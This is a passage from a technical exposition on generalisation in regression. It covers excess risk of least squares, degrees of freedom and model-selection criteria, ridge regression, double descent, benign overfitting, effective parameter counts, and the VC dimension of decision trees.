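As p rises from 10 to 90, p/n grows ninefold, but the excess risk at new inputs grows 89-fold, from 0.11 to 10. At p = 99 the expected error is infinite. As p approaches n, the training inputs usually hardly vary along some direction in feature space, so the estimated slope in that direction is mostly noise. This adds little error at the training inputs, where the slope multiplies small values, but new inputs often lie further out in that direction. With 90 standard Gaussian features and 100 examples, the sum of squared training inputs along the worst direction is typically below 1, compared with an average of 100 across directions.

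When n is much larger than p, the excess risk is close to σ²p/n. The usual rule of thumb of ten examples per feature works well here, since it gives an excess risk of about 11% of σ². Reducing the excess risk to a fraction c of σ² requires n = p + 1 + p/c examples, which is 11p + 1 for c = 0.1.

### How far the exact result extends

The formula for new inputs assumes Gaussian features, which are close to the best case. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) proves that the excess risk is at least σ²p/(n − p + 1) for every distribution of features. At n = 100 and p = 90 this lower bound is 8.2σ², against 10σ² for Gaussian features. When the truth is linear, least squares is also minimax, meaning that no other method has a lower worst-case excess risk over all possible true weights. Any method that beats it must therefore favour some weights over others.

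Some feature distributions are much worse. A feature that is zero on most inputs may be zero on every training input, and then the data contain no information about its weight. Since that weight could be arbitrarily large, the worst-case risk is infinite. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, simulated 100 examples with 50 strongly correlated features. The Gaussian formula for the extra error at new inputs was extremely accurate for Gaussian features and very accurate for uniform ones, but much too low for heavy-tailed ones.

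The formulas also assume that the regression includes every feature that matters. If the features are independent and Gaussian, any omitted ones act as extra noise. Suppose there are 90 features, σ² = 1, and n = 100. The first ten features each contribute 0.5 to the variance of the labels, and the other eighty contribute 0.005 each. With no features, the error at new inputs is 6.4. With the first ten, it is 1.4 × 1.11, or about 1.56. Adding forty of the weak features lowers the effective noise variance from 1.4 to 1.2 but raises the error to 2.42, and with all ninety the error is 11. All ninety features affect the labels, but 100 examples are too few to estimate the weak ones well enough to reduce the error.

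### Degrees of freedom

Counting features works for least squares, but many methods have no obvious count. The statistician Bradley Efron proposed a more general measure based on how strongly each label pulls its own fitted value:

df = (1/σ²) Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

The degrees of freedom of a method are the sum, over the training examples, of the covariance of yᵢ and ŷᵢ, divided by the noise variance σ², with the inputs held fixed. For any method of the form ŷ = Sy, where S does not depend on the labels, each covariance is σ² times the i-th diagonal entry of S, so the degrees of freedom are tr(S). For least squares this gives p. Wang, Zhao and Fan (2023), in *Degrees of Freedom*, work through other cases. Predicting the mean of the labels everywhere uses one degree of freedom, since each label has weight 1/n in the mean. Averaging the labels of the k nearest training examples, counting the point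 itself, uses n/k. With 100 examples and five neighbours that is 20, although the method has no fitted coefficients.

Efron's optimism theorem connects this measure to overfitting. Janson, Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Effective Degrees of Freedom*, give a short proof. Let μᵢ be the expected label at the i-th training input and yᵢ* a new label there. The new label is independent of the fit, so

E(yᵢ* − ŷᵢ)² = σ² + E(μᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

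The training label is not independent of the fit, and this lowers its expected squared error by twice the covariance:

E(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² = σ² + E(μᵢ − ŷᵢ)² − 2Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

Subtracting and averaging over the examples gives

error on new labels − training error = (2σ²/n) df

The left-hand side is the optimism of the training error. The theorem holds for any fitting method and any true relationship, as long as the errors all have variance σ². For least squares, the optimism is 2σ²p/n, which matches the difference between the first two error columns of the table. For a method that fits every training label exactly, each covariance is σ² and df = n, so the optimism is 2σ², as in Curth's example of a curve through every training point.

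### Mallows's Cp and AIC

The theorem suggests a way to estimate test error without a test set. Mallows's Cp, introduced in 1973, is the training error plus 2σ²p/n. On average it equals the error on the same inputs with new labels, so a practitioner can choose the set of features with the lowest Cp. Replacing p with df extends it to other methods.

Akaike's information criterion (AIC) starts from the likelihood of the data and adds a penalty for each parameter. For Gaussian errors of unknown variance, it is n ln(training error) + 2 df, up to a constant. When df is small compared with n, the training error is close to σ², so changing it by a small amount δ changes its logarithm by about δ/σ². Multiplying Cp by n/σ² gives the same trade-off between training error and df, so the two criteria usually agree.

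Cp and AIC can rank regressions differently when p is close to n. Suppose the ten-feature regression in the table already contains every feature that matters, so the features added in the larger regressions contribute only noise. Cp averages 1.10, 1.50 and 1.90 for the three regressions, which ranks them correctly, but 1.90 is far below the last regression's error of 11 at new inputs. Putting the average training errors into the AIC formula gives about 9, 31 and −50. Lower is better, so AIC would choose the ninety-feature regression, which predicts worst. When the training error is near zero, its logarithm lowers AIC by more than the penalty raises it.

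Generalised cross-validation divides the training error by (1 − df/n)². For the three regressions this gives 1.11, 2.00 and 10.0, close to the true errors at new inputs. Rosset and Tibshirani also derive an exact correction for Gaussian features, which adds σ²(p/n)(p + 1)/(n − p − 1) to Cp. With 100 examples and 50 features, it estimated the error at new inputs much more accurately than leave-one-out cross-validation when the true function was linear. When the true function was nonlinear, its estimate's mean squared error was up to ten times that of cross-validation, because the correction leaves out the extra error that a wrong model makes at new inputs. Cross-validation includes this error because it predicts each example from a fit to the others.

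### Ridge regression

Ridge regression adds a penalty λ times the sum of squared weights to the squared error. The fitted values are X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, so the degrees of freedom are again a trace:

df = Σ s/(s + λ)

The sum runs over the p eigenvalues s of XᵀX. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the training inputs' squared components along one direction in feature space, and ridge multiplies the least-squares fit in that direction by s/(s + λ). A direction counts as nearly one degree of freedom when s is much larger than λ and almost none when s is much smaller.

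Suppose there are 100 features, with ten eigenvalues equal to 100 and ninety equal to 1. Least squares uses 100 degrees of freedom. Ridge regression with λ = 10 uses about 17, of which the ten large eigenvalues contribute 10 × 100/110 = 9.1 and the ninety small ones contribute 90 × 1/11 = 8.2. With 200 examples and σ² = 1, the optimism falls from 1.0 to 0.17. But ridge keeps only 9% of any real effect in the ninety small directions, so it does badly if the labels depend mainly on those.

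Raising λ always lowers the degrees of freedom in this formula. In the example, they fall from 55 at λ = 1 to 6 at λ = 100, while the parameter count stays at 100. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) uses the same measure to show that ridge can make a regression with more predictors than observations behave like a low-dimensional one.

The effective dimension also depends on the number of examples. Ten times as much data of the same kind would raise the eigenvalues to about 1,000 and 10. With λ still at 10, the degrees of freedom would rise from 17 to 55, because the penalty would shrink the weak directions less. The ratio of degrees of freedom to examples would still fall, from 8.6% to 2.7%.

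*Effective Dimension and Generalization of Kernel Learning* (Zhang, 2002) applies this idea to kernel methods, which fit a linear function of a very large or even infinite set of features computed from the input. Zhang's effective dimension is the same sum, but it uses the eigenvalues of the average of xxᵀ over the data distribution instead of those of XᵀX. These are roughly s/n, so the penalty is also measured per example. The sum never exceeds the true dimension, and it is at most B/λ if every input's feature vector has a squared length of at most B.

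This bound is finite even with infinitely many features. If B = 1 and we set λ = 1/√n, the effective dimension is at most √n, which is 100 for 10,000 examples. The ratio of effective dimension to number of examples is then at most 1/√n, and Zhang proves that the excess risk shrinks at least that fast, up to a constant. The excess risk can shrink much faster when the eigenvalues decay quickly. For the exponential kernel on inputs between −1 and 1, the effective dimension grows only like ln n/ln ln n. Zhang concludes that for a given sample size, a kernel method is no more powerful than learning in a suitable finite-dimensional space.

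Degrees of freedom describe the error at the training inputs. Rosset and Tibshirani prove that the average error of least squares is never lower at new inputs than at the training inputs, but ridge regression with a heavy penalty can have lower error at new inputs. In a simulation with 100 features, 300 examples and no signal, the part of the error due to noise in the fit was about a quarter lower at new inputs than at the training inputs when the penalty λ was very large.

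### What searching for features costs

So far the features were fixed in advance. In practice, people often look through many features and keep the ones that fit best. Best-subset selection runs least squares on every subset of features and keeps the best subset of a given size, or the one with the best trade-off between fit and size. The final regression has k coefficients, but the labels were also used to choose its features.

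Suppose we have 100 uncorrelated features, none of which affects the labels. In units of σ, the estimated coefficient of each feature, suitably scaled, is a standard normal number z, and including the feature lowers the sum of squared training errors by z². A feature chosen in advance lowers it by 1 on average, so it uses one degree of freedom. The best of the 100 lowers it by the largest of 100 squared standard normal numbers, which averages about 7.7, so a regression on that feature alone uses about 7.7 degrees of freedom.

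*Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (Tibshirani, 2014) defines search degrees of freedom as the degrees of freedom in excess of the number of kept features. With 100 examples and 100 uncorrelated features that have no predictive value, this excess peaks at 48, when selection keeps every feature with |z| above 1. Selection then keeps about 32 features on average, so the total is about 80 degrees of freedom. The average training error is 0.20σ². If we compute Cp by counting only the 32 kept features, we get 0.83σ², which looks better than the error of σ² from predicting zero everywhere. With 80 degrees of freedom, Cp is 1.80σ², which is the correct error on new labels.

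The number of degrees of freedom that the search adds depends on the true relationship between the features and the response. If ten of the 100 features have coefficients eight times as large as the noise and selection keeps ten features, it finds the same ten in practically every sample, and the search adds almost no degrees of freedom. If selection keeps only five, many subsets of the strong features fit about equally well, and the search adds more than 30. Correlated features can also increase the number. In a simulation with 20 examples and ten features, selection kept just under three features on average and used about nine degrees of freedom.

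The lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, also selects features, because the penalty sets some weights to exactly zero. Its degrees of freedom equal the expected number of features it keeps. Searching for features adds degrees of freedom here as well, but the lasso also shrinks the weights it keeps, which exactly cancels the increase. Shrinkage can also give a model with many nonzero coefficients few degrees of freedom. *Understanding Randomization in Greedy Model Search* (Chen, Klusowski and colleagues, 2025) considers a procedure that adds k randomly chosen features one at a time and averages the resulting regressions over many random choices. If the features are uncorrelated, the average is the full least-squares fit multiplied by k/p. It generally has p nonzero coefficients but exactly k degrees of freedom. Regression trees, which search for split points, have more degrees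 of freedom than leaves.

### The objection that degrees of freedom are a flawed metaphor

Janson, Fithian and Hastie argue that degrees of freedom are a poor measure of a model's complexity. Their simplest example has two observations, both with true mean A and noise of variance 1, and one feature for each observation. The method keeps the better of the two features, so it predicts the larger observation exactly and zero for the other. When A = 10,000, simulation gives about 5,630 degrees of freedom for this method, although the full regression with both features has only two.

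This happens because a tiny change in the noise determines which fitted value is near 10,000 and which is zero. Each fitted value jumps by about A depending on whether its own label is the larger, so its covariance with the label is proportional to A. The two covariances add up to about 0.56A, which grows without limit as A increases. The paper proves that for any method that minimises squared error over a closed set that isn't convex, there are some true means at which the degrees of freedom grow without limit as the noise shrinks. A set isn't convex if the straight line between two of its members can leave the set. Models with one nonzero weight form such a set, because the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) has two nonzero weights.

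The problem also appears in less contrived data. With 50 examples and 15 Gaussian features that all affect the labels, best-subset selection used more than 15 degrees of freedom for several subset sizes below 15, although the full regression uses exactly 15. Janson and colleagues tried a few random data sets before finding one where the effect was substantial. In Tibshirani's calculations, selecting half of 100 strong features uses well over 300 degrees of freedom.

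Kaufman and Rosset (2013), in *When Does More Regularization Imply Fewer Degrees of Freedom?*, prove that least squares with a convex constraint on the weights never has more degrees of freedom than unconstrained regression on the same features. But a tighter constraint can give more degrees of freedom than a looser one. In their lasso example, with three features and 1,001 examples, the degrees of freedom are higher at a penalty of 0.5 than at 0.1. The more heavily penalised fit has both a higher training error and a larger optimism, so its expected prediction error is also higher.

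Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, measure a method's complexity by the number of Gaussian features least squares would need to have the same generalisation gap at new inputs. For d features, the least-squares gap is σ²(d/n + d/(n − d − 1)), so with 100 examples a gap of 2σ² corresponds to about 58 features. This number cannot exceed n − 1, because the least-squares gap becomes infinite at d = n − 1. The measure still depends on the true relationship, and a smaller model can get a higher value than a larger one.

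These results are consistent with the optimism theorem. In the example with two observations, the training error is about 5,640 per observation lower than the test error. But the training error is about 50 million, because the model has to predict zero for an observation near 10,000. Nearly all of the test error is approximation error, and the optimism is about 0.01% of it. The degrees of freedom are large because they measure the optimism in units of σ², which is tiny compared with the model's squared errors.

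The objection is more serious when the ratio is used as an explanation. For least squares and ridge regression, we can calculate the degrees of freedom from the inputs and the penalty before seeing any labels, so df/n predicts the optimism. For best-subset selection, the degrees of freedom depend on the unknown true weights and the noise. We can estimate them by simulation or from the test error, but then df/n only restates the gap it is supposed to explain. The number of features kept is known in advance, but it can be far below the degrees of freedom, as in the search through 100 useless features. It can also rank models wrongly. In the data set with 15 features, the full regression has a smaller optimism than several of its subsets.

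## Linear regression with more features than examples

For Gaussian features, the expected error of least squares at new inputs becomes infinite at p = n − 1. When p > n, XᵀX has no inverse, so the usual formula for the weights fails. Regression is still possible, and its error falls again as p grows. Since the error falls while p/n rises, any measure of dimension that explains the error in this range must be something other than the number of features.

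### Choosing among perfect fits

With more features than examples, infinitely many weight vectors usually fit every training label exactly. Suppose the only training example has features (1, 2) and label 5. The weights (5, 0), (1, 2) and (−95, 50) all fit it, as does any pair with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. All of these have zero empirical risk, so ERM gives no reason to prefer one over another. The usual choice is the minimum-norm interpolator, which has the smallest sum of squared weights. Here it is (1, 2), whose squares sum to 5.

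These weights are a multiple of the training input. With more examples, the minimum-norm weights are a weighted sum of the training inputs:

β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

Any other interpolator equals β̂ plus a vector orthogonal to every training input. Adding this vector leaves the training predictions unchanged and increases the norm of the weights.

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, call this method "ridgeless" regression because ridge regression approaches it as the penalty shrinks to zero. Gradient descent, which lowers the squared error in small steps, reaches the same solution if the weights start at zero. Each step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to the weights, and only one interpolator is such a sum. An ordinary training algorithm can therefore favour small weights without a penalty on large ones.

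An interpolator has n degrees of freedom whatever p is, so the ratio of degrees of freedom to examples is 1 at both p = n and p = 100n. The ratio therefore cannot explain any difference in error between the two.

### The double descent experiment

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) measured that difference on 10,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They computed p random Fourier features from each image x. Each feature is a wave e^(iv·x), where i is the square root of −1 and v is a direction drawn at random. They then fitted the digit labels by least squares, using the minimum-norm solution when p exceeded n.

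For small p, the test error fell and then rose, as the classical account predicts. It peaked at p = 10,000, the interpolation threshold, where the classifier had no predictive ability. Beyond the threshold the error fell again, to below the lowest value it had reached with fewer features than examples. A kernel method that corresponds to infinitely many features did better than any finite p. Belkin and colleagues named the curve "double descent" and reported similar curves for neural networks, random forests and boosted trees.

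They attribute the fall in error past the threshold to the length of the weight vector, which peaked with the error and then shrank. With more features, more functions interpolate the data, so the shortest weight vector among them is shorter. For these features, shorter weight vectors correspond to smoother functions, which suit images of digits. In a one-dimensional illustration, they fitted two curves through the same ten points, one with 40 random piecewise-linear features and the other with 4,000. The length of the weight vector, scaled by the square root of the number of features, was about 695 for the first curve and 159 for the second, which also looked much smoother.

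Researchers had seen the peak before. A historical note cited in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) credits a 1989 paper by Vallet and colleagues as perhaps the first to show it in minimum-norm regression. Earlier researchers called it "peaking" and mostly varied the number of examples for a fixed model. Belkin and colleagues suggest that statisticians overlooked the second descent because they used either a small fixed set of features or a rich set with a smoothing penalty, which hides the peak. Curth and colleagues add that much classical theory measured error at the training inputs with fresh labels, where every interpolator has the same error and a second descent cannot occur.

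### The error on both sides of the peak

Hastie and colleagues derive the curve for a simple case. The features are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance 1, and r² is the sum of the squared true weights. A method that always predicts zero then has an excess error of r². Let n and p grow while γ = p/n stays fixed. The excess error of minimum-norm regression approaches

σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1

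The expression for γ < 1 is the limit of σ²p/(n − p − 1), the excess risk of ordinary least squares with Gaussian features.

Past the threshold, the term with r² is the error from the part of the true weight vector that β̂ misses. The n training inputs span only an n-dimensional subspace of the p-dimensional feature space, and β̂ lies in that subspace. Even if the labels contain no noise, β̂ therefore recovers only the part of the true weight vector in that subspace, which on average has a fraction n/p of the vector's squared length.

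The term with σ² comes from noise in the labels and equals σ² times the average trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. The matrix XXᵀ has the same structure as XᵀX with examples and features exchanged, so for Gaussian features the noise term is σ²n/(p − n − 1), the earlier formula with n and p swapped.

The table uses the limiting formulas with σ² = 1 and r² = 4. Its last column is for ridge regression with the best possible penalty.

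| p/n | Lost signal | Noise | Excess error, minimum norm | Excess error, tuned ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 1.40 |
| 1.1 | 0.36 | 10.00 | 10.36 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.56 |
| 10 | 3.60 | 0.11 | 3.71 | 3.69 |

The peak comes entirely from noise. At p/n = 1.01, noise contributes 100 to the excess error, compared with 0.04 from the lost signal. If σ² were zero, the error would be zero up to p = n and then rise steadily towards 4.

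The noise has this effect because, near p = n, some weighted combination of the training inputs almost cancels out. The same combination of the label errors does not cancel, so the fit needs large weights to reproduce it. For Gaussian features, if the squared coefficients of the combination sum to one, its smallest possible length is roughly √p − √n. With 100 examples, that is about 0.5 at p = 110 and 4.1 at p = 200, so reproducing the same label error takes a weight vector more than eight times as long at p = 110 as at p = 200.

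More data can also increase the error. With p fixed at 100, raising n from 50 to 90 lowers p/n from 2 to 1.11 and raises the excess error from 3.0 to 9.4. In the older literature, the peak usually appears in this form, with n varying and p fixed.

The same formulas suggest that small weights are not a complete explanation. Hastie and colleagues calculate the squared length of β̂, which past the threshold is r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1). In the example, it falls from 13.6 at p/n = 1.1 to 3.0 at p/n = 2 and 0.5 at p/n = 10. The error also falls at first, but it rises after p = 2n because the weights have become much shorter than the true ones. Short weights help on MNIST because the right answer there is close to a smooth function.

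### Adding features to a fixed problem

Each row of the table describes a different problem, and in each one the p features carry the whole signal. Adding features to a single problem also reduces the extra noise from signal that the model leaves out.

In an example from Hastie and colleagues, the share of the signal outside the first p features is (1 + γ)^(−a), where γ = p/n and a sets how fast the share shrinks. With a = 1, signal strength r² = 5 and noise variance σ² = 1, predicting zero has an excess error of 5, and no model with p < n does better. The lowest error is 4.62, at about p = 5.3n, so the best interpolator is only about 8% better than predicting zero.

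The second descent goes much further when the features are redundant. Suppose 20 hidden variables determine the labels, and every feature is a noisy measurement of some combination of them. Each extra feature then helps to average out the noise. Hastie and colleagues find that the error keeps falling as p grows past n, much like the MNIST curve. Here 20 describes the problem's dimension better than p does, however large p becomes.

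### What ridge regression does to the peak

A well-chosen ridge penalty removes the peak. For uncorrelated features, with the squared error averaged over the examples, the best penalty is λ = σ²γ/r². In the table's example, tuned ridge has an excess error of 1.56 at p = n, where the minimum-norm error is infinite. Tuned ridge is no worse than minimum-norm regression at any p.

The penalty can be chosen without knowing σ² or r². Hastie and colleagues prove that choosing it by leave-one-out cross-validation gives the same error in the limit as the best penalty. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for certain regressions with uncorrelated features, performance under the optimal penalty never worsens as the sample or the model grows.

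The best model size depends on the penalty. In the example with a = 1, tuned ridge does best at about p = 1.4n, with an excess error of 4.16. Minimum-norm regression does worst near that size. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) concludes that double descent has little practical relevance, because researchers do not expect it under the usual kinds of regularisation.

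However, Hastie and colleagues find that with the 20 hidden variables and many features, the best ridge penalty shrinks to zero even when the labels are noisy. The noise in the features already acts like a ridge penalty, so a further penalty only removes signal.

### Benign overfitting

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, work out when a minimum-norm fit can absorb all the label noise and still predict almost as well as possible. The answer depends on the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the features' covariance matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the inputs along one direction in feature space. Set aside the k directions with the most variance and measure the rest in two ways:

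r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)/λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)²/(λ²_{k+1} + λ²_{k+2} + …)

Both are effective ranks, which count the remaining directions but give less weight to weak ones. If m directions remain and all have the same variance, both equal m. If one direction dominates, both are close to 1.

Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. Up to constant factors, the excess error due to noise is then

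σ²(k*/n + n/R_k*)

The term k*/n is the usual error from fitting k* features to n examples. The term n/R_k* is the error from spreading the remaining noise over the other directions, and it falls as their number rises. These terms bound the excess error from below as well as above, so overfitting is benign only if both are small, which requires few fitted directions compared with n and many remaining ones. If k* exceeds some constant fraction of n, the excess error is at least a constant fraction of σ².

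Suppose n = 1,000, with 10 eigenvalues of 1 and 100,000 eigenvalues of 0.0001. The small eigenvalues sum to 10. For k below 10, r_k is at most 20, far less than n. At k = 10 it is 10/0.0001 = 100,000, so k* = 10 provided that the constant is no more than 100. R₁₀ is 10²/(100,000 × 0.0001²) = 100,000. The noise term is therefore σ²(10/1,000 + 1,000/100,000) = 0.02σ², or 2% of the noise variance, even though the regression has about 100 features per example and fits every noisy label.

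Along the 100,000 weak directions, each training input has a squared length of about 10, and the weak parts of two different inputs are nearly at right angles, with an inner product of around 0.03. The fit can therefore match one example's label error with little effect on its predictions for other inputs. To fit an error e, it adds e/10 times the weak part of that input to the weights, which changes the prediction at a new input by only about 0.003e. A thousand such changes, independent of each other, add up to a variance of 0.01σ².

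The ten strong directions account for the other 0.01σ². The weak directions add about 10 to each diagonal entry of XXᵀ and almost nothing elsewhere, which has the same effect as a ridge penalty of 10. Each strong direction has an eigenvalue of about 1,000 in XᵀX, so the fit keeps 1,000/1,010, or 99%, of the signal in that direction. The fit is close to a ridge regression on ten features, with a small spike added at each training point. Least squares on the ten strong features alone would give 0.0101σ², so interpolation adds another 0.01σ².

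The result is sensitive to the eigenvalues. With 10,000 weak directions of variance 0.001, the total weak variance is still 10, but n/R₁₀ rises to 0.1. If the eigenvalues are 1/k², then r_k is roughly k, so k* grows in proportion to n. The term k*/n therefore doesn't shrink as n grows, and some constant fraction of the noise remains however much data is added.

Bartlett and colleagues show that for a fixed infinite list of eigenvalues, benign overfitting requires the eigenvalues to decay only just fast enough for their sum to be finite. Among lists of the form k^(−α) ln^(−β)(k + 1), it occurs only when α = 1 and β > 1. The conditions are much looser when the dimension is large but finite. Even if the original eigenvalues shrink exponentially, adding a little equal variance in far more than n directions is enough.

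These conditions limit only the error from noise, so a model can satisfy them and still learn almost none of the signal. Learning the signal requires separate conditions. Bartlett and colleagues bound the lost signal by a term that grows with r₀/n, which is 0.02 in the example. If the true weights lie along the ten strong directions, the fit loses only about 0.01% of the signal's variance. If they lie along the weak directions, it loses about 99%, because 1,000 examples span only a hundredth of those directions.

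### A fixed number of fitted directions

Curth and colleagues analyze the same fit by counting parameters. They prove that minimum-norm regression makes exactly the same predictions as a two-step procedure. The first step builds n perpendicular axes for the space spanned by the training inputs, without using the labels. The second step runs ordinary least squares on the n coordinates along those axes. The predictions match because β̂ is a weighted sum of training inputs, so a prediction at a new input depends only on the part of that input that lies in their span.

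Once p exceeds n, adding features no longer adds fitted dimensions. The regression still fits n coefficients, and the extra features change only the axes. These axes are the principal components, ordered by how much the training inputs vary along them.

Curth and colleagues repeated the Fourier-feature experiment on 10,000 MNIST images, separately varying the number of components in the regression and the number of excess features, which serve only to build the components. With the number of excess features fixed, the test error was U-shaped in the number of components. With the number of components fixed, the error fell steadily as they added excess features. The original experiment raises the number of components until it reaches n and then raises the number of excess features, so its error follows a U and then falls again, which is the double descent curve.

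They could move the peak by switching at a smaller number of components, or remove it altogether. Switching back and forth several times gave several peaks. A second descent appeared even in models that never fitted the training data exactly, so interpolation does not cause the error to fall.

The extra features help by making the components better conditioned. In the experiment, the training inputs varied substantially more along their weakest components as p increased, so label errors had less effect on the weights. This agrees with the calculation for Gaussian features, where the length of the shortest combination of inputs grows like √p − √n.

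### Test-time effective parameters

Degrees of freedom describe only the training inputs, so Curth and colleagues propose a count that applies to any inputs. Write the prediction at an input x as a weighted sum of the training labels, s₁(x)y₁ + … + sₙ(x)yₙ. For m test inputs x₁, …, xₘ, the number of test-time effective parameters is

p_test = (n/m) Σⱼ [s₁(xⱼ)² + … + sₙ(xⱼ)²]

A prediction that depends mainly on a few labels has a long weight vector and a high count, while one that averages over many labels has a low count. The k nearest neighbours method gives weight 1/k to each of k labels, so the squared weights sum to k × 1/k² = 1/k at every input. This gives p_test = n/k, which matches the method's degrees of freedom. At the training inputs, the same formula gives p for least squares and n for a linear method that interpolates.

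Label noise adds σ² times the sum of squared weights to the variance of a prediction. The count is therefore n times the average of this added variance over the test inputs, divided by σ². In the benign overfitting example, the count is 1,000 × 0.02 = 20, although the regression has 100,010 features.

For uncorrelated features, p_test/n is γ/(1 − γ) below the threshold and 1/(γ − 1) above it. With 100 examples, p_test is about 11 for 10 features and 900 for 90 features. Past the threshold, it is 1,000 for 110 features, 100 for 200 and about 11 for 1,000. So p_test is high where the error is high, and it falls past the threshold even though p keeps rising.

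Curth and colleagues plotted the test error of the Fourier-feature regressions against this count in place of p. The points from beyond the threshold folded back, and the curves were U-shaped again. The formulas of Hastie and colleagues show the same thing. Write v for p_test/n. Past the threshold, the excess error equals

r²/(1 + v) + σ²v

As v rises, the first term falls and the second grows, as in the classical trade-off. With r² = 4 and σ² = 1, the minimum is at v = 1, or p = 2n. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* reports a similar fall in the test-time count for large neural networks.

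### Prediction or redescription

p_test agrees with the test error partly by definition, because σ²p_test/n is the noise part of that error. Curth and colleagues are in effect plotting a sum against one of its terms. Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, object that such measures define complexity implicitly through the generalisation error, so double descent disappears "by construction".

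Their own measure uses only the features. It is 1 minus the squared cosine of the angle between the feature vectors of two random inputs, averaged over many pairs. It is 0 if all feature vectors are parallel and close to 1 if they are nearly at right angles. It rises with the number of Fourier features, and on MNIST the test error plotted against it still has a second descent.

For Fourier features, that measure does not depend on n, so it cannot locate a peak that moves with n. It also gives the same value to minimum-norm and ridge regression on the same features, although their excess errors at p/n = 1.1 in the table are 10.36 and 1.71.

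Allerbo and Schön's objection also goes too far, because p_test doesn't always track the test error. It leaves out bias, the error that remains after averaging over the noise. In the case with 100 training examples, regressions with 10 and 1,000 features both have a p_test of 11, but their excess errors are 0.11 and 3.71 because the larger regression fails to recover most of the signal. A method that always predicts zero has a p_test of zero and an excess error of 4.

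As with degrees of freedom, whether we can calculate the count in advance depends on the method. For linear regression with fixed features, we can calculate it before seeing any labels, and if we know σ², we can also calculate the error due to noise. For methods that use the labels to choose their features, we can calculate the count only after fitting, though we never need test labels. In both cases, the count depends on more than p and n.

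Wilson prefers another effective dimension, a sum like the degrees of freedom of ridge regression but computed from the curvatures of the training loss. Wilson argues that it rises up to the interpolation threshold and then falls along with the test error. Curth and colleagues reply that such a measure does not fall in linear regression once p exceeds n. With uncorrelated features of fixed scale, n of the curvatures are positive and grow with p, so each of their terms approaches 1 and the sum approaches n.

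The best evidence that a variance-type measure has predictive value comes from model selection. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* scores a model by how much its predictions vary from one training sample to another. For minimum-norm regression with fixed training inputs, a limit of this score is the noise variance that p_test measures. Nikolaou estimates the score by training two copies of the model on separate halves of the data and comparing their predictions on unlabelled inputs. On 15 real data sets with noisy labels, choosing among overparameterised models by this score gave 60% less regret (the shortfall from the best candidate) than choosing by validation on held-out labels.

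The score fails when the candidates include models that underfit. A heavily penalised linear model makes nearly the same predictions whatever sample it is trained on, so it gets an excellent score even if those predictions are wrong.

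## Decision trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree passes an input through a series of threshold tests, such as whether a customer's age is at most 40, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. For linear regression with fixed features, we can calculate an effective dimension before seeing any labels. But the algorithm that grows a tree uses the labels to choose the tests, so, as with best-subset selection, the finished model can look much simpler than the search that produced it.

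### Growing a tree

The usual algorithm starts with all the training examples in one group. For every feature, it tries a threshold between each pair of neighbouring values and calculates the squared error that would remain if each side predicted the mean of its own labels. It keeps the split with the lowest total error, then repeats the process on each side. For classification, most programs replace the squared error with a measure of how mixed the labels in a group are.

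Suppose a training set has four examples, with a single feature equal to 1, 2, 3 and 4 and labels 1, 2, 8 and 9. Predicting the mean label, 5, for every example gives a total squared error of 50. Splitting after the first or the third example lowers it to 28.7, and splitting in the middle lowers it to 1, so the algorithm splits in the middle. Two more splits give every example its own leaf and reduce the error to zero.

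The tree-growing algorithm is greedy: it makes the best immediate split without considering later ones. Suppose the label is +1 when two features have the same sign and −1 otherwise, with all four sign combinations equally common. No single split beats guessing, but three splits classify every input correctly. A greedy tree may therefore have a higher training error than the best tree of the same size, so tree growing only approximates ERM.

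A decision tree grown without a stopping rule keeps splitting until every leaf contains one example or several with the same label. It has then memorised its training labels, including their noise. If each leaf contains one example, the tree's prediction at a new input is the label of a single training example, so Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024), in *Why do Random Forests Work?*, treat the fully grown tree as a nearest-neighbour method whose distance measure comes from the data. The prediction includes that label's noise, so even when the true values at the training input and the new input are identical, the expected squared error is about 2σ², where σ² is the noise variance.

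### The VC dimension of a tree

A tree with a single split and two leaves is a decision stump. Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2022), in *Generalization Properties of Decision Trees on Real-valued and Categorical Features*, found its exact VC dimension, which had long been an open problem. For ℓ real-valued features, it is the largest d for which

C(d, ⌊d/2⌋) ≤ 2ℓ

where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. This gives 2 for one feature, 6 for ten and 9 for a hundred.

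d cannot be larger because stumps can isolate only so many groups of points. If d points are ranked by one feature, a threshold can cut off only the k lowest or the k highest. Each feature therefore isolates at most two groups of size k, and ℓ features isolate at most 2ℓ. To shatter the points, stumps must be able to isolate all C(d, k) groups of size k, so C(d, k) can be at most 2ℓ for every k. This limit is tightest when k is half of d, where C(d, k) is largest.

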